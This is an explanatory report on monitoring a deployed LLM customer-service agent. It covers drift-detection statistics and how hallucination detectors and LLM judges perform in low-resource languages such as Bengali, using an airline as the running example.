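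Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by writing the false answers themselves, but such answers often contain clues that natural errors lack. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu controlled for such clues and compared 22 detection methods on 12 open models, most established methods performed near chance. Only two probes, both trained on activations from the upper layers, consistently did better, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu had developed one of them. Good labels are even scarcer in languages other than English.

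An operator can avoid some of these problems by labelling its own traffic, although recall is hard to measure this way. Precision can be measured by checking only the alarms, but measuring recall also requires finding the errors that the detector missed. In the example with 1% false answers, only about 2 in 1,000 unflagged answers are false. If people label 1,000 answers chosen at random from all traffic, they will find about 10 false ones. If the detector caught 8 of these, its true recall could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

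### False alarms that accumulate

Drift monitors also accumulate false alarms because they run repeatedly. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 18 false alarms a year on a system that never changes (365 × 0.05). The chance of at least one in the first 30 days is 79%. Testing each of 20 servers separately makes it easier to find a fault that affects only one of them, but raises the total to about 365 false alarms a year.

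The simplest remedy is to repeat the test with fresh samples after every alarm and act only if the second test also raises an alarm. False alarms then fall from 18 a year to about one. But if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, both will detect it on the same day only 64% of the time.

Another option is a stricter threshold. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.014% on each daily test. That lower rate raises the minimum detectable drift by two-thirds, and the airline would need almost three times as many test questions each day to detect drift as small as before.

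A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots the daily score against its normal range. The basic version raises an alarm when the score falls more than three standard deviations below its usual average. It considers only today's score, so it is slow to detect small declines. A CUSUM chart also uses earlier scores:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

Here zₜ is how far today's score is below average, in standard deviations. The chart raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. On a healthy system, zₜ averages zero, so S tends to fall by 0.5 a day and stays near zero. If the score drops by one standard deviation, S rises by 0.5 a day on average and passes a threshold of 4.77 after about ten days.

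The table compares average waiting times, assuming that daily scores are independent and normally distributed with a known average. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation.

| Rule | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a drop of 0.5 SD | 1 SD | 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily test at 5% | 20 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Three-standard-deviation limit | 741 | 161 | 44 | 6 |
| CUSUM, threshold 4.77 | 743 | 35 | 10 | 4 |

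If the airline asks 200 test questions a day and the agent normally gets 90% right, the standard deviation of the daily score is about 2 percentage points. The CUSUM chart would take ten days to detect a fall to 88%, compared with four days for the daily test, but it would raise a false alarm about once every two years instead of every three weeks.

A sequential test lets the operator check after every answer. Suppose the agent normally fails 10% of test questions and the airline wants to know if this rises to 15%. The test starts with a score of M = 1 and updates it after each question:

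new M = old M × (probability of this result at 15%) / (probability at 10%)

A wrong answer multiplies M by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, and a right one multiplies it by 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.944. If the agent hasn't changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944). By Ville's inequality, M then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. The airline can therefore limit its overall chance of a false alarm to 5% by raising an alarm when M reaches 20.

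This flexibility makes the test slower. If the failure rate is already 15% when the test begins, M has an 80% chance of reaching 20 within roughly 370 questions. A single test planned in advance needs about 250.

Detection takes much longer if the agent works well at first. After 1,000 questions at the normal failure rate, M has typically fallen to about 1/50,000, and it then takes about 1,100 questions at the higher rate to reach 20. Resetting M to 1 whenever it falls below 1 prevents this and turns the test into a form of CUSUM. False alarms will then happen eventually, so the airline has to choose how far apart they should be. With 200 questions a day, a threshold of 73,000 guarantees an average of at least a year between false alarms, and the test detects a rise to 15% after about 900 questions, or four to five days.

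All these guarantees depend on a correct baseline. If the airline measures normal accuracy on an unusually good day, later scores will look low even though nothing has changed, and false alarms will be much more frequent than calculated. It should measure the baseline over several weeks, using more questions than any single daily test, and measure it again after every deliberate change.

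## Do hallucination detectors work in low-resource languages?

Suppose the airline opens a route to Dhaka and its agent starts answering customers in Bengali. More than 200 million people speak Bengali, but researchers usually class it as a low-resource language, meaning little text is available for training and testing models. Models make more mistakes in such languages. Detectors may also work less well in them, because developers have mostly built and tested detectors in English.

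Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* They gave four Mistral and Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the same questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Three tasks tested factual recall by asking for a place's capital, country or official language. Many of the places were obscure, such as Irion County in Texas. The other two tasks, which had no Urdu version, used multiple-choice questions on science and humanities subjects. Each task had about 2,500 questions per language.

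The study tested probes, which read the model's activations, and two methods that compare repeated answers, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. The probes read the final layer at the first token of the answer. The table shows averages across the four models, with each probe trained and tested in the same language.

| Task | Correct answers, English → Bengali | Probe AUROC | SelfCheckGPT AUROC | Semantic entropy AUROC |
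|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% → 28% | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.74 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.61 |
| Countries | 78% → 28% | 0.84 → 0.82 | 0.76 → 0.64 | 0.77 → 0.70 |
| Official languages | 81% → 31% | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.68 → 0.66 |
| Science | 61% → 42% | 0.80 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.54 | 0.62 → 0.56 |
| Humanities | 66% → 42% | 0.79 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 0.53 | 0.61 → 0.56 |

On the three recall tasks, the models' accuracy was 62% to 64% lower in Bengali than in English, while the probes' AUROC was only 1% to 6% lower. The pattern was similar in Urdu. The probes also did better than the two sampling methods, but an operator without white-box access could use only the sampling methods.

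Datta and colleagues suggest that detection holds up because it is simpler than generation. A model writing Bengali has to choose each token from a huge vocabulary, whereas a detector chooses between two labels. As evidence, they compare the entropy of the two, which measures how widely each spreads its probability. For Mistral 24B, the entropy of the first answer token rose from 0.33 on English questions about capitals to 1.76 on Urdu ones. The probe's entropy barely changed on questions about countries, from 0.30 to 0.34, but more than doubled on capitals, from 0.21 to 0.46. Low entropy also doesn't show that a detector is correct, because it can assign high probability to the wrong label.

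A detector that worked equally well in both languages would still leave Bengali-speaking customers worse off than English-speaking ones. A detector with an AUROC in the high 0.70s could catch roughly 70% of false answers while wrongly flagging roughly 30% of correct ones. At each language's average accuracy on the capitals questions, 11% of the English answers that passed such a detector would be false, compared with 52% of the Bengali answers.

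### The ratio of the two losses

To compare the two losses, Datta and colleagues divide the change in accuracy by the change in AUROC, both measured in points out of 100, and take the logarithm:

score = log₁₀(|accuracy in English − accuracy in language L| / |AUROC in English − AUROC in language L|)

On Bengali questions about capitals, Llama 70B's accuracy fell 49 points, from 86 to 37, and the probe's AUROC fell 11 points, from 80 to 69. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of these changes, 49/11, which is 0.65. A score of 0 means that the two changed equally, and a score of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much. On Bengali science questions, the same model's accuracy fell 10 points and the AUROC fell 9, so the score was 0.05.

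A high score doesn't mean that the detector is good. SelfCheckGPT scored 1.0 for Llama 70B on the Bengali science questions because accuracy fell by 10 points while the AUROC only went from 0.54 to 0.55. With AUROCs that low, the detector was close to guessing in both languages.

The ratio is also unstable when the AUROC hardly changes. For Mistral 24B on capitals in Bengali, accuracy fell by 51 points and the probe's AUROC rose by 1 point, so the ratio was 51. If the AUROC had risen by 4 points, the ratio would have been about 13. When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data, that probe's AUROC typically varied by 2 or 3 points, so chance could change the ratio this much.

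Another problem is that guessing at capitals gives an accuracy near zero, while a detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. A fairer comparison is the share of its margin above guessing that each one lost. In the Llama 70B example, accuracy lost 57% of its margin and the probe lost 37%. The probe still held up better, but by much less than the ratio of 4.5 suggests.

The same adjustment changes the result for multiple-choice questions, where guessing among four options gets 25% right. In Bengali, the models lost 53% of their average margin above guessing on science questions, and the probes lost 47%. Both lost 59% on humanities questions. The claim that detectors degrade less than the models therefore holds for short factual answers, where the probes lost only 3% to 17% of their average margin, but not for these multiple-choice questions.

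Guessing may explain part of the difference. If a model guesses, its right answers are luck, so nothing in its activations should distinguish them from its wrong ones. Mistral 7B got 23% of the Bengali science questions right, no better than chance, and its probe had an AUROC of 0.52. Llama 70B got 64% right, and its probe had an AUROC of 0.75.

The SelfCheckGPT results need particular caution. Datta and colleagues used a version that compares sequences of words rather than the more accurate one that asks a language model to judge. They report that the number of sampled answers made almost no difference, but their figures for the Mistral models contradict this. For Mistral 24B on English questions about countries, the AUROC was 0.81 in the main results but averaged 0.60 across runs with 10, 15 and 20 samples.

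### Probes trained only on English

The probes' good results on factual recall depended on having labelled answers in the language being tested. An airline is more likely to have a probe trained on English conversations. Datta and colleagues also tested a probe trained on English and one trained on all the languages together. The table gives average AUROCs for a second version of the probe, which reads the output of the model's attention mechanism.

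| Task and test language | Trained on the test language | Trained on English only | Trained on all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Capitals, Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Countries, Bengali | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Countries, Urdu | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Official languages, Bengali | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Official languages, Urdu | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
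| Science, Bengali | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Humanities, Bengali | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

On the recall tasks, the English-trained probes' average AUROC was 20% to 38% lower in the four other languages than in English. Even in German, a high-resource language, a probe trained on English had an average AUROC of only 0.62 on questions about countries, compared with 0.88 for one trained on German. A probe can therefore perform much worse in a language it wasn't trained on, even when the model has seen plenty of text in both languages.

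Datta and colleagues explain this with a simplified example in which a probe reads a single number. In English, false answers cluster around −5 and correct ones around 5, so the probe learns to flag anything below zero. In Urdu, false answers cluster around 10 and correct ones around −10. The two groups are even easier to separate, but the English rule misclassifies nearly every answer. Real probes rarely failed this badly. Most English-trained probes stayed above 0.5 in other languages, although Mistral 7B's fell to 0.41 on capitals in Urdu.

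Training on all the languages restored most of the performance, but the training data included the test language, so the result doesn't show that adding Hindi and Urdu training data would help with Bengali if the airline had no Bengali labels. The probes also had about 2,000 labelled answers per task in each language, and the experiments don't show how well they would do with a few hundred.

### Aligning one language with another

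An operator without those labels may be able to adjust the activations instead. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, in eight languages, whether 1,500 claims were true. The verdicts of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.86 in English and 0.52 in Arabic. A probe reading the same model's activations reached 0.87 in Arabic, so the activations contained information about the claims' truth that was missing from the verdicts.

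They corrected this by shifting and rotating the activations for each language:

new h = (h − m_L) R + m_E

h is the list of activations for a claim, m_L and m_E are the average activations in language L and in English, and R is a rotation. The researchers chose R to bring the activations for 750 translated claims as close as possible to those for the English originals. The Arabic AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.84, and across all the models the correction closed 75% of the gap with English. Calculating the rotation requires translations but no true-or-false labels, although they used labels to choose which layers to correct. None of the eight languages was low-resource. The method improved the models' verdicts on claims supplied to them, which is a different task from detecting errors in their own answers.

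*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) included two low-resource languages, Khmer and Lao. It used probes to detect questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" For Qwen2.5 7B, an English-trained probe was 89% accurate in English and 79% accurate in Khmer, even at the layer where probes transferred best. Mapping one language's activations onto another's with a linear transformation nearly closed such gaps. After this mapping, the most accurate probe for Khmer in a larger Qwen model was trained on Malay (88%), and the most accurate for Lao was trained on Thai (87%).

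Probes transferred best in the middle and upper-middle layers and less well in the final ones. Datta and colleagues probed only the final layer, so their English-trained probes might have done better on an earlier one. But a false premise is visible in the question, so probes that detect false premises may transfer more easily than probes that detect false answers.

How well a detector transfers between languages also depends on the model. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested detectors on six models' own answers to the same questions in English and Arabic. Phi-4-mini's detector had an AUROC of 0.78 on Arabic answers whether it was trained on English or Arabic. For Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, the AUROC was 0.79 with Arabic training and 0.43 with English training, which is worse than guessing. The test set had only about 190 questions, but a difference that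 large is unlikely to be chance.

A detector's threshold may not transfer to another language even when its ranking of answers does. Alansari and colleagues found that token probabilities were systematically lower in Arabic than in English, and rescaled each language's measurements separately. An airline that flags answers below a probability chosen on English traffic could flag many more correct answers in another language, and the AUROC wouldn't reveal this because it measures only ranking.

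### MultiHaluDet

Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) report much higher scores in *MULTIHALUDET*. They tested a detector on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B in English, French, Bangla (Bengali) and Amharic, which has the least training text of the four. The questions and answers came from HaluEval and TriviaQA. The table gives each model's AUROC, with Mistral first.

| Language | HaluEval | TriviaQA | Best other method on TriviaQA |
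|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.85 / 0.84 |
| French | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| Bangla | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.69 / 0.68 |
| Amharic | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.54 / 0.53 |

The scores fall as the language becomes rarer in the models' training data. Alvi and colleagues attribute the Amharic result to the models' weak factual recall in that language, which leaves less useful information in their activations. The paper doesn't report how many questions the models could answer in each language, so readers can't calculate the ratio of the drop in detection scores to the drop in recall.

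These scores can't be compared directly with those of Datta and colleagues, because the detectors had different jobs.

| | Datta and colleagues | Alvi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | The model being probed, answering in the test language | Existing answers, translated from English |
| Source of the labels | Comparing each answer with a reference | Copied from the English version |
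| Part of the model read | Final layer, first answer token | Up to 32 layers, whole text |
| Classifier | One small neural network | A larger network feeding six classifiers |

The source of the answers probably matters most. In the TriviaQA test, the correct answers came from the dataset and the false ones from another model, Gemma 2 2B. A detector can do well on such data by learning how the two sources differ, and some of those differences may survive translation. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found similar shortcuts in the English HaluEval. Alvi and colleagues' description of their method mentions only the question and answer, but they show examples that also include a passage containing the correct answer. If the detector received those passages, it could have relied partly on whether the answer matched the text.

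One way to test for such clues is the wording-only classifier in *How High Is 0.6?*. Unless a probe beats this classifier, its score is weak evidence of what the model knows. To test transfer between languages, researchers should train the wording classifier on the same source data as the probe, then apply it unchanged to the new language. None of the 13 methods that Alvi and colleagues used for comparison is such a control.

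MultiHaluDet's greater complexity may also account for some of the difference. On English TriviaQA, a simpler classifier that read only the last token's final layer scored 0.84 for Mistral and 0.80 for Llama 2, close to the English results of Datta and colleagues. But restricting MultiHaluDet to the final layer lowered its AUROC by only about 5 points, so the extra layers can't explain the whole gap.

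Alvi and colleagues also don't specify whether they trained MultiHaluDet on English alone or on the translations too. They say that it needs no "language-specific fine-tuning", but they seem to mean that the language model stays unchanged. The experiments with English-trained probes suggest that the choice of training languages could determine whether the detector is useful or close to guessing.

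Datta and colleagues' results are the better guide for the airline's Bengali service because their models wrote their own answers in Bengali. An AUROC of 0.74 to 0.82 on short facts is plausible if the airline has white-box access and about 2,000 labelled Bengali answers of each kind. If it has only a probe trained on English, it should expect an AUROC closer to 0.6 until a test on its own Bengali traffic shows otherwise.

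## Why is it hard to test monitors in low-resource languages?

To test whether a monitor works in Bengali, the airline needs Bengali questions, the agent's answers, and labels showing which answers are false. Few such test sets exist, so researchers tend to translate an English set, label the answers with a simple program, or use a language model to write the errors or grade the answers. These shortcuts are often less accurate in a language with little training text, and a monitor's poor score may therefore be partly due to errors in the test.

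### Translated questions

Datta and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to translate their factual-recall questions from English. Team members, including native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, then checked 50 question-answer pairs per task in each of four languages. They judged about 90% of the 600 translations correct. Bengali scored 92%, and the lowest score was 80%, for Hindi questions about official languages. But each sample was so small that if 46 of 50 translations are correct, the true share could be anywhere from 81% to 97%.

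Names and abbreviations were a common problem in translation. Some of the translation models the team tried turned the company name Future Shop into the Hindi for "shop of the future", and one spelled out the letters in "Kingston Rd" instead of writing "Road". When a mistranslation changes what a question is about, the model being tested can't give the expected answer, and the test counts its reply as a hallucination. GPT-4o-mini handled names better, and most of its remaining errors were typos or variant spellings.

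Translation also limits what a test can cover. The team left out questions about awards, partly because the models mistranslated the acronyms. An airline's policies are full of fare codes and abbreviations, so a test set without them may be easier than the airline's real traffic.

### Right answers with the wrong spelling

A text-matching rule labeled an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. An annotator checked 750 of Llama 70B's answers and agreed with the rule in over 95% of English cases and over 88% of non-English cases. In Bengali, agreement was 96% on countries, 82% on capitals and 78% on official languages.

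The rule made different mistakes in different languages. In English, it sometimes accepted a false answer because the right one was already in the question. For example, when asked for the capital of Houghton County, Llama answered Hancock instead of Houghton, but the rule accepted the reply because it also mentioned "Houghton County". In the other languages, it mostly erred by rejecting correct answers that were spelled differently from the reference, such as Llama's Bengali spelling of "Kingstown".

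These mistakes could account for much of the measured gap between languages. By this rule, Llama 70B got 86% of capitals right in English and 37% in Bengali, a gap of 49 points. The annotator disagreed with the rule on 10% of the English answers and 18% of the Bengali ones. If the rule wrongly accepted all the disputed English answers and wrongly rejected all the disputed Bengali ones, the true figures would be 76% and 55%, a gap of 21 points. This is an extreme case based on 50 answers per language, but some of the apparent hallucinations in Bengali are probably just spelling differences. The mistakes also lower detectors' scores, because a detector that correctly passes an oddly spelled answer is counted as having missed a hallucination.

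### Errors inserted by a language model

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, avoided human labelling. They built their test set, MultiWikiQHalluA, from Wikipedia articles paired with questions whose answers appear word for word in the article. GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to make a fact, date or number wrong, usually subtly, and labelled the characters it had changed.

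The released data cover 215 languages and the trained classifiers cover 30 European ones, but the published hallucination rates cover only four. The table shows the share of answers in which a classifier flagged at least one token.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Four larger models | 1–3% | 4–6% | 8–13% | 18–27% |

The paper reports accuracy scores for the classifiers only in Danish and German, where their F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the altered tokens was 0.87 and 0.86. But those tests used more errors inserted by GPT-5-mini, so they don't measure how well the classifiers detect errors that models make on their own.

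An inserted error is a small change to an otherwise correct answer, such as an altered date. A model that performs poorly in Icelandic may instead garble a name, answer a different question or merge two facts from the article. A classifier trained on altered dates may not detect these errors.

The classifier could also learn the shortcut of flagging any wording that isn't in the article, because the correct answers in its training data all appear there word for word and the altered ones mostly don't. Icelandic nouns change form with their role in the sentence, so a classifier that did this would flag a correct answer whose nouns take a different form than in the article. It isn't known whether the classifiers do this, but Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may inflate the rates, particularly in lower-resource languages.

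### When people label the same text

ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, also used a language model to insert errors, this time GPT-4 in 30 languages. For five of these languages, they paid people to mark the errors in the same texts without seeing GPT-4's record. The table shows their main detector's F1, out of 100, with each set of labels.

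| Source of labels | German | Russian | Turkish | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's record | 89.5 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 82.5 | 69.7 |
| Human annotators | 65.0 | 65.5 | 72.5 | 61.6 | 58.7 |

The score fell by 11 to 25 points with the same texts and detector. A detector trained on errors inserted by one model seems to learn partly what that model records as an error, which isn't always what a reader would mark as one.

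The human labels are uncertain too. On average, the annotators agreed with GPT-4's record more than with one another. Where five people had labelled the same text, the researchers kept the labels of the person who agreed most with GPT-4, which probably made the fall in F1 look smaller. The annotators thought 47% of the errors they marked were unlikely to fool a reader, so the detector may do worse on more convincing ones.

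None of the five languages is low-resource. For the other 25 languages, the only labels are GPT-4's.

### Hallucination rates inherit the detector's errors

An automatic checker's false alarms inflate the hallucination rates it produces and can create an apparent gap between languages. Suppose a model gives false answers 2% of the time in both English and Icelandic, and the checker catches 80% of them in each language. If it also wrongly flags 1% of correct English answers and 17% of correct Icelandic ones, it will flag about 3% of all English answers and 18% of all Icelandic ones. Thoresen and Smart report almost the same figures, 3% and 19%, for their largest model. The 17% false-alarm rate is invented, and the model may well hallucinate more in Icelandic, but the published results can't rule out that false alarms explain the gap.

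ul Islam and colleagues try to correct for detector errors:

estimated rate = share flagged × precision / recall

This works only if precision is the same in the test set and in the traffic, but a test set full of inserted errors will usually give a higher precision. A safer correction uses the false-alarm rate:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Both rates have to come from labelled answers in the language concerned, which are the very thing that low-resource languages lack.

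The estimates of ul Islam and colleagues changed little when they replaced GPT-4's labels with human ones. Llama's rate in Arabic, for example, went from 9.2% to 10.2%. This is less reassuring than it looks because their formula uses only the ratio of precision to recall, so the estimate stays the same if both fall by half.

Thoresen and Smart found higher hallucination rates in lower-resource languages, while ul Islam and colleagues found no apparent link between hallucination rates and how much digital text a language has. The studies used different tasks, models, languages and detectors, so it isn't clear which result would hold for an airline.

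### LLM judges grade the same answer differently

An LLM judge can grade answers in many languages without a labelled test set, but its grades may depend on the language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five judges grade correct answers to the same questions in different languages, 25 in total. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

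A kappa of 1 means the judge always gave the same verdict in every language, and 0 means agreement was no better than chance. The average was about 0.3, and consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages.

Kappa can be misleading when a judge accepts almost every answer, because chance agreement is then very high. The last column below, calculated from the two before it, shows how often a judge gave the same verdict on the same answer in two languages.

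| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 98% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, question answering | 79% | 0.07 | 69% |

GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, but on the easier task it changed its verdict far more often than GPT-3.5 did. Llama was inconsistent by either measure. Every answer the judges evaluated was correct, so the study can't show whether they would catch false ones. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out that a judge can also be consistently wrong. That paper's base judge had kappas between 0.20 and 0.55 on six datasets.

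The inconsistency is partly systematic. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested four LLM judges and four reward models (models trained to score responses) on professional translations of the same content in 23 languages. Lower-resource languages tended to get higher scores, and the judges' averages differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale of 1 to 5. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were among the highest-scoring languages, and English, French and Italian were among the lowest. The models seemed to give higher scores when they were less certain, although uncertainty didn't explain the whole effect.

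A common check on judges, whether they pick the better of two responses in the same language, would miss this bias. Most of the evaluators did so over 90% of the time. But when Zhou and colleagues applied a single pass mark to all languages, the share of responses that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. An airline that used one pass mark would therefore probably let more bad answers through in some languages than in others.

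Changing the judge's prompt may not help. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested nine kinds of prompt with four judges in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource. Translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. The largest drop in any language was 2.16 points, in Yoruba. Part of Gemma's rise may reflect its unusually low scores with the basic English prompt. On translation tasks, the judges agreed moderately about which prompts gave higher scores in high-resource languages (a correlation of 0.46) and hardly at all in low-resource ones (0.04).

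Judges can also be unreliable within one language. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) asked a small Qwen model to choose between a good answer and a damaged copy, then swapped their order and asked again. The model chose the same answer both times in 63% of English cases and 48% of Swahili cases. The test started from only ten answers per language, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Few researchers have examined these problems. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges in a large archive of language research. Only 33 of them used a judge to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings, and most of those used only one.

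### Better precision, more missed errors

Even with perfect labels, a monitor can look better in a test in the language where it leaves customers worse off. Suppose a detector has 70% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate in both English and Bengali, and checks 1,000 answers in each. Suppose also that 14% of the English answers and 63% of the Bengali answers are false, the rates measured for Llama 70B on questions about capitals.

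| | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 140 | 630 |
| Caught | 98 | 441 |
| Missed | 42 | 189 |
| Sound answers flagged | 172 | 74 |
| Precision | 36% | 86% |
| False answers among those not flagged | 6% | 39% |

The detector's precision is higher in Bengali only because there are more errors to find. More than four times as many false answers reach Bengali-speaking customers as English-speaking ones. But a reviewer who sees that most Bengali alarms are real and most English ones aren't might conclude that the detector works better in Bengali.

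The high error rate does make recall easier to measure. If Bengali speakers label 300 randomly chosen answers from the agent, they will find about 189 false ones, enough to estimate recall to within about 7 percentage points. Labeling 300 answers in English would turn up 42 false ones, for a margin of about 14 points. The airline's main difficulty in Bengali is finding qualified people to label the answers.

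### When the mix of languages changes

A monitor that averages over live traffic can mistake a change in customers for a change in the model. The overall rate is

overall rate = Σ (share of traffic in each language × rate in that language)

In the example above, the detector flags 27% of English answers and 51.5% of Bengali ones. If Bengali grows from 5% to 20% of traffic after the Dhaka route opens, the overall share of flagged answers rises from 28.2% to 31.9%. With 10,000 answers a week, that rise is far too large to be chance, but the model hasn't changed in either language.

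An average judge score could move the other way. If a judge scores Bengali half a point too high, the same shift in traffic would raise the average by 0.075 points, even though customers are getting more false answers. Actual errors in the Bengali answers would lower it, so the average could rise, fall or stay the same.

The airline can avoid this problem by calculating a separate rate for each language and weighting the rates by fixed language shares, such as last month's. A change in the combined rate then can't come from the language mix alone, though it may still come from customers asking different questions. A monitor that sends the same test questions every day doesn't need this correction because its language mix never changes.

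Splitting traffic by language is hard. *Are you speaking my languages?* (2026), which studies voice assistants, warns that users' language settings misclassify people who are bilingual or switch languages as they speak. Software that identifies a text's language can also fail. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English prompts, one such tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English. The airline may need a separate category for mixed-language conversations.

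Small samples are also a problem. Suppose Bengali is 5% of traffic and the share of false Bengali answers rises from 63% to 73%. The overall rate rises by only half a percentage point. To detect that rise 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the airline would need about 87,000 labelled answers from before the change and as many from after. If it tested Bengali answers separately, it would need about 340 from each period. But a random sample of 200 answers a week would include only about ten in Bengali, so collecting 340 would take about 34 weeks. The airline should therefore sample Bengali answers at a higher rate than others.

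There seems to be no published test of a drift monitor on multilingual traffic. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) comes close, but it uses "score drift" to mean differences between languages rather than changes over time. Scores differed between English, Mandarin and Cantonese in 14 of its 27 sets of equivalent questions. In the most extreme case, the agent scored 24 in English, 23 in Mandarin and 15 in Cantonese. No language always scored lowest, so an operator couldn't correct the scores by adding a fixed number of points for each language.

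An operator could run a basic two-part test on its own saved conversations. It would first change the proportions of English and Bengali while keeping the model the same, which should raise no alarm. It would then replace some of the correct Bengali answers with false ones, leave the English answers alone, and measure how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. The second part matters because real changes can affect languages unequally. When Kaplan stored a model's weights at 3 bits, for example, quality fell almost twice as far in Chinese as in English.
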